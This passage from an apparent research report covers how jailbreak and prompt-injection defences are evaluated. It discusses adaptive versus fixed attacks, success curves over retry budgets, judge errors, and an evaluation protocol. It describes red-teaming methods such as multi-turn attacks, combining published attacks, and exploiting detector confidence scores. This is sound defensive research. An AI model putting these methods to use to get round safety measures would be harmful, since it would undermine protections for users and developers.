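These results don't measure how often an ordinary jailbreaker would succeed. Most of the 12 defences target prompt injection, the attackers had large amounts of computing power, and those attacking the detectors could see the detectors' confidence scores. Adaptive attackers also don't defeat every defence. GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was under 4%.

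Other comparisons found smaller gaps. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest ASR, averaged over several defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on a small Qwen model. On a Llama model, it rose by 11.5 points. The gap evidently depends on the defence, the model and the attackers' effort, so adding a standard margin to a static score cannot correct it.

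### Success as a curve over the budget

An ASR also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose defence A has an independent 2% chance of failing on each try, whatever the attacker's goal. Defence B always fails on 8% of goals and never on the others. The retry formula gives the following ASRs.

| Tries per goal | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 8% |
| 50 | 64% | 8% |
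| 150 | 95% | 8% |

A looks four times as safe as B when the attacker gets one try, but B looks eight times as safe as A when the attacker gets 50. Reporting the whole curve across numbers of tries avoids having to choose between these results.

The part of the curve that matters depends on how many points an attacker loses per try. In a calculation made for this report using the running example, each attacker gains 100 points from a success. If they lose 1 point per try, the defender loses about 4,760 points under A, where each attacker makes up to 150 tries, and 400 under B. If they lose 3 points per try, the attackers don't attack A, but they still try once against B, where 8 of the 100 succeed and the defender again loses 400 points.

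Rankings of real attacks can reverse in the same way. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that made small random changes to the text did worse on the first try but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

Feng and colleagues explain such reversals by differences between goals. They assume that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries N, the ASR is then approximately

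1 − C × N^(−α),

where C and α depend on the distribution. A larger α means that the remaining goals fall faster. If testers have measured the ASR after n tries, they can estimate it after N tries as

1 − (1 − ASR after n tries) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if an attack has reached 40% of its goals after 100 tries, the formula predicts 76% after 1,000 tries if α = 0.4, but only 52% if α = 0.1. Predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

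The formula assumes that tries are independent, so it doesn't describe an attacker who learns from replies. It also implies that the attacker eventually achieves every goal, which would be wrong for defence B. Testers should use it only to extend a measured curve.

### Budgets and judges change the ranking

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a published ASR comes from the budget and how much from the judge. They first ran the five multi-turn attacks with up to 50 exchanges and each attack's own judge. They then reran the attacks with a limit of ten exchanges and no restarts, with a requirement that three judges agree, or with both changes. The table shows the results against GPT-5.

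| Attack | Own budget and judge | Small budget | Three judges agree | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rises from last place to second, and Foot-In-The-Door falls from second place to last. Foot-In-The-Door lost 59 points when three judges had to agree, but only 6 when it had fewer exchanges. Requiring agreement may reject some real successes, so the last column may not show the true rates, but it compares the attacks more fairly because all five face the same rule.

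The researchers then combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's way of revising them and controlling the conversation. The combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models. So even a developer who has tested every published attack may have missed a stronger one that combines parts of them.

### Errors by the judge

A judge may also give inconsistent verdicts. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) collected repeated verdicts from two judge models on four attacks against small and medium-sized open models. Attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when a success required ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of one out of one. The rate for the PAIR attack, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks' ranking by success rate stayed the same, and the drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was zero.

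Counting a reply as harmful only after ten harmful verdicts in a row gives a lower attack success rate, but not necessarily a more accurate one. A reply that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time probably is harmful, yet it has only a 35% chance of passing this test (0.9^10). A judge at temperature zero gives the same verdict each time, but that verdict can be wrong. Measuring a judge's accuracy requires comparing its verdicts with careful human decisions, because repeating them only measures its consistency.

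Accuracy can also differ between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation for a single try as

expected ASR = TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s),

where s is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example, attacks on two models really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. It nevertheless reports 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. Testers who know the TPR and FPR for each model can solve the equation for s and correct the result.

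False positives inflate the measured ASR much more when the attacker gets more tries. Suppose the model never gives harmful help, but the judge mistakes each reply for a success with an independent probability of 5%. The measured ASR would be 5% after one try and 92% after 50. Testers who report a curve over many tries should therefore check the apparent successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did.

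### Single messages, replays and adaptive attackers

A multi-turn test can use a fixed script or an attacker who reacts to the defender. *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares both with a single-message test. The defender is a model that advises whether a message is fraudulent. This is not strictly jailbreaking, but the defender faces a similar choice between refusing early and refusing too often.

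In the single-message test, the model received only the final message of a fraud attempt. In the replay test, it received a scripted conversation one message at a time. In the adaptive test, the attacker rewrote each later message after seeing whether the model had rejected the previous one, replied with a question or complied. The score is the share of fraud attempts the model had rejected by the end of each round, averaged over the rounds, so earlier refusals raise it more.

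The model scored 0.775 on single messages, 0.847 in the replay and 0.838 against the adaptive attacker. It did better in the longer tests, presumably because it had more than one chance to refuse. Adaptation made hardly any difference, since the 95% intervals for the replay (0.77 to 0.91) and the adaptive test (0.76 to 0.91) almost coincide. But this attacker was weak because it saw only the label of the defender's last action and relied mostly on templates, so the result shows that an adaptive attacker isn't necessarily a strong one.

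Results on benign conversations changed the verdict on one apparent improvement. Jiang and colleagues gave the model extra data about links between senders, organizations and requests, including a risk score. The model's score on the replay test rose to 0.978, and the share of frauds it complied with fell from 7.5% to zero. But it also rejected 84% of benign conversations, up from 36%. At the running example's prices, preventing 7.5 points of successful attacks justifies at most 3.8 points of extra refusals, but refusals rose by 47.5 points.

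The researchers traced most of the problem to how the model used the data. Risk scores for benign cases were correctly low, but the mere presence of a risk report made the model suspicious. A test on fraud cases alone would have counted that suspicion as a success.

### A protocol

This report derives the following protocol from the game, though other researchers have recommended most of its parts.

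Testers should know the refusal policy, including the odds of any random choice but not its outcome. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets the same condition in its protocol for agents, which also measures how much useful work the system still does. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports only results from attackers who know the defence, and names the one defence that the researchers lacked the resources to test this way. Testers should also know whether the developer uses decoy answers, and should count only genuine answers as successes. A policy that relies on deterrence needs a further test with attackers who don't know the policy, because they may attack even when it isn't worthwhile.

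The developer should state what each side remembers between turns, sessions and accounts. Jain and colleagues treat this memory as part of the measurement, and their attackers did much better when they could see their earlier attempts. A test can also switch off the defender's memory by accident. If the testing program opens a new account for every attempt, no account-level rule can take effect. If the developer exempts test accounts from bans, attackers lose nothing by failing.

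Testers should fix the number of turns, retries, sessions and accounts in advance, and report the ASR at several budgets within those limits. They should also estimate what the attacker would spend on replacement accounts, which they can do without buying any by multiplying the number of accounts the defender would have closed by the price of a new one. As in the earlier account example, a higher price can make a success far more expensive for the attacker without changing the ASR.

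A developer should use several attackers, including people and at least one program that reads the replies, and should emphasize the highest attack success rate (ASR) instead of the average. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that testers should report a distribution of results even for a single attack, because its variants can differ. But picking the highest of many noisy results exaggerates the ASR. If ten attacks each have a true ASR of 10% and testers try each on 50 goals, the highest measured ASR will average about 17%. Testers can avoid this by choosing the best attack on one set of goals and measuring its ASR on another.

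Testers should also run the same version of the defence, with the same thresholds and memory, on benign conversations of similar length and topic. They should continue these conversations after a false alarm to count the turns a user loses to an escalating policy. Developers can then report over-refusal next to the attack success rate (ASR).

Finally, each rate needs a confidence interval. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a defence stopped 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. The adaptive test had only 30 scenarios, which gives a 95% interval of 70% to 95%, so the difference could be due to chance. A more elaborate attack failed in all 30, but that result is compatible with a true ASR of about 10%. To be 95% confident that an attack succeeds on fewer than 1% of goals, testers need about 300 goals with no successes. Repeated tries at one goal don't count as separate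 goals, since a model that refuses once will often refuse again.

An interval around a measured success rate applies only to the attackers tested. An untested attacker could have a success rate above the interval's upper end, however many goals the testers use.

### Expense, realism and comparability

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale human testing is expensive, and automated attacks can need many thousands of queries. Testers can reduce the work, though. If they record when each success occurred, a run of 50 tries also gives the results for every smaller budget, and Feng and colleagues' formula can extend the curve to larger budgets. Testers can also stop early if a simple attack breaks the defence.

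When the budget is too small to run every attack, testers must choose which to run. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies how to choose from a fixed library of attacks, using the results on earlier requests to set priorities for later ones. The security games described earlier could also help a developer divide reviewers among domains. A developer that still cannot afford a strong test can publish the results of a weak one, but should claim only that the defence resisted the attacks tested.

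Another objection is that real jailbreakers seldom know the policy or have a cluster of processors. Gilmer and colleagues criticize defence research for studying games that don't correspond to any real security concern, and ask researchers to specify what attackers want, know and can do. The objection is a good reason not to treat an unlimited attacker's ASR as a forecast, but it doesn't justify testing only weak attackers, who may become stronger when somebody publishes or automates a method.

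Testers can report results for attackers with different levels of knowledge and resources, so they don't have to settle which attacker is realistic. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) expresses jailbreak risk as a function of computing power, which separates attacks that are possible from those that are feasible. *Composable Trust for Language Models* gives results for attackers with different amounts of information. Its best-informed attacker did no better than one who saw only the outputs, but the test had only 30 scenarios and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

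The hardest problem is comparing defences. If testers design a different attack for each defence, a lower ASR may mean a better defence or a less inventive tester. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences. A fixed test set applies the same attacks to every defence, but it can rank them wrongly. In 2024, CYGNET looked stronger than RR on a fixed test set until people attacked both.

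As a partial solution, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers first define what counts as success, which goals they are sampling and what the attacker may do, and compare attack success rates (ASRs) only if these definitions match. They did not match in one published comparison of an attack with an ASR of 89% and another with 31%. The first attack succeeded if any of 392 replies was harmful, while the second had a single reply. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies would give a 98% chance of at least one success.

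Evaluators also need to choose goals carefully. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case. A high attack success rate (ASR) on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

Two teams can reasonably compare their results, even if their attacks differ, when they agree on the goals, the budget, the judge and the information given to attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes a step-by-step plan for such evaluations, on the grounds that clear problem statements speed up progress. Testers will still differ in skill, but developers can reduce these differences by having the same team attack every defence for the same number of hours. They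 can also keep a fixed test set to check that a new version still resists old attacks.
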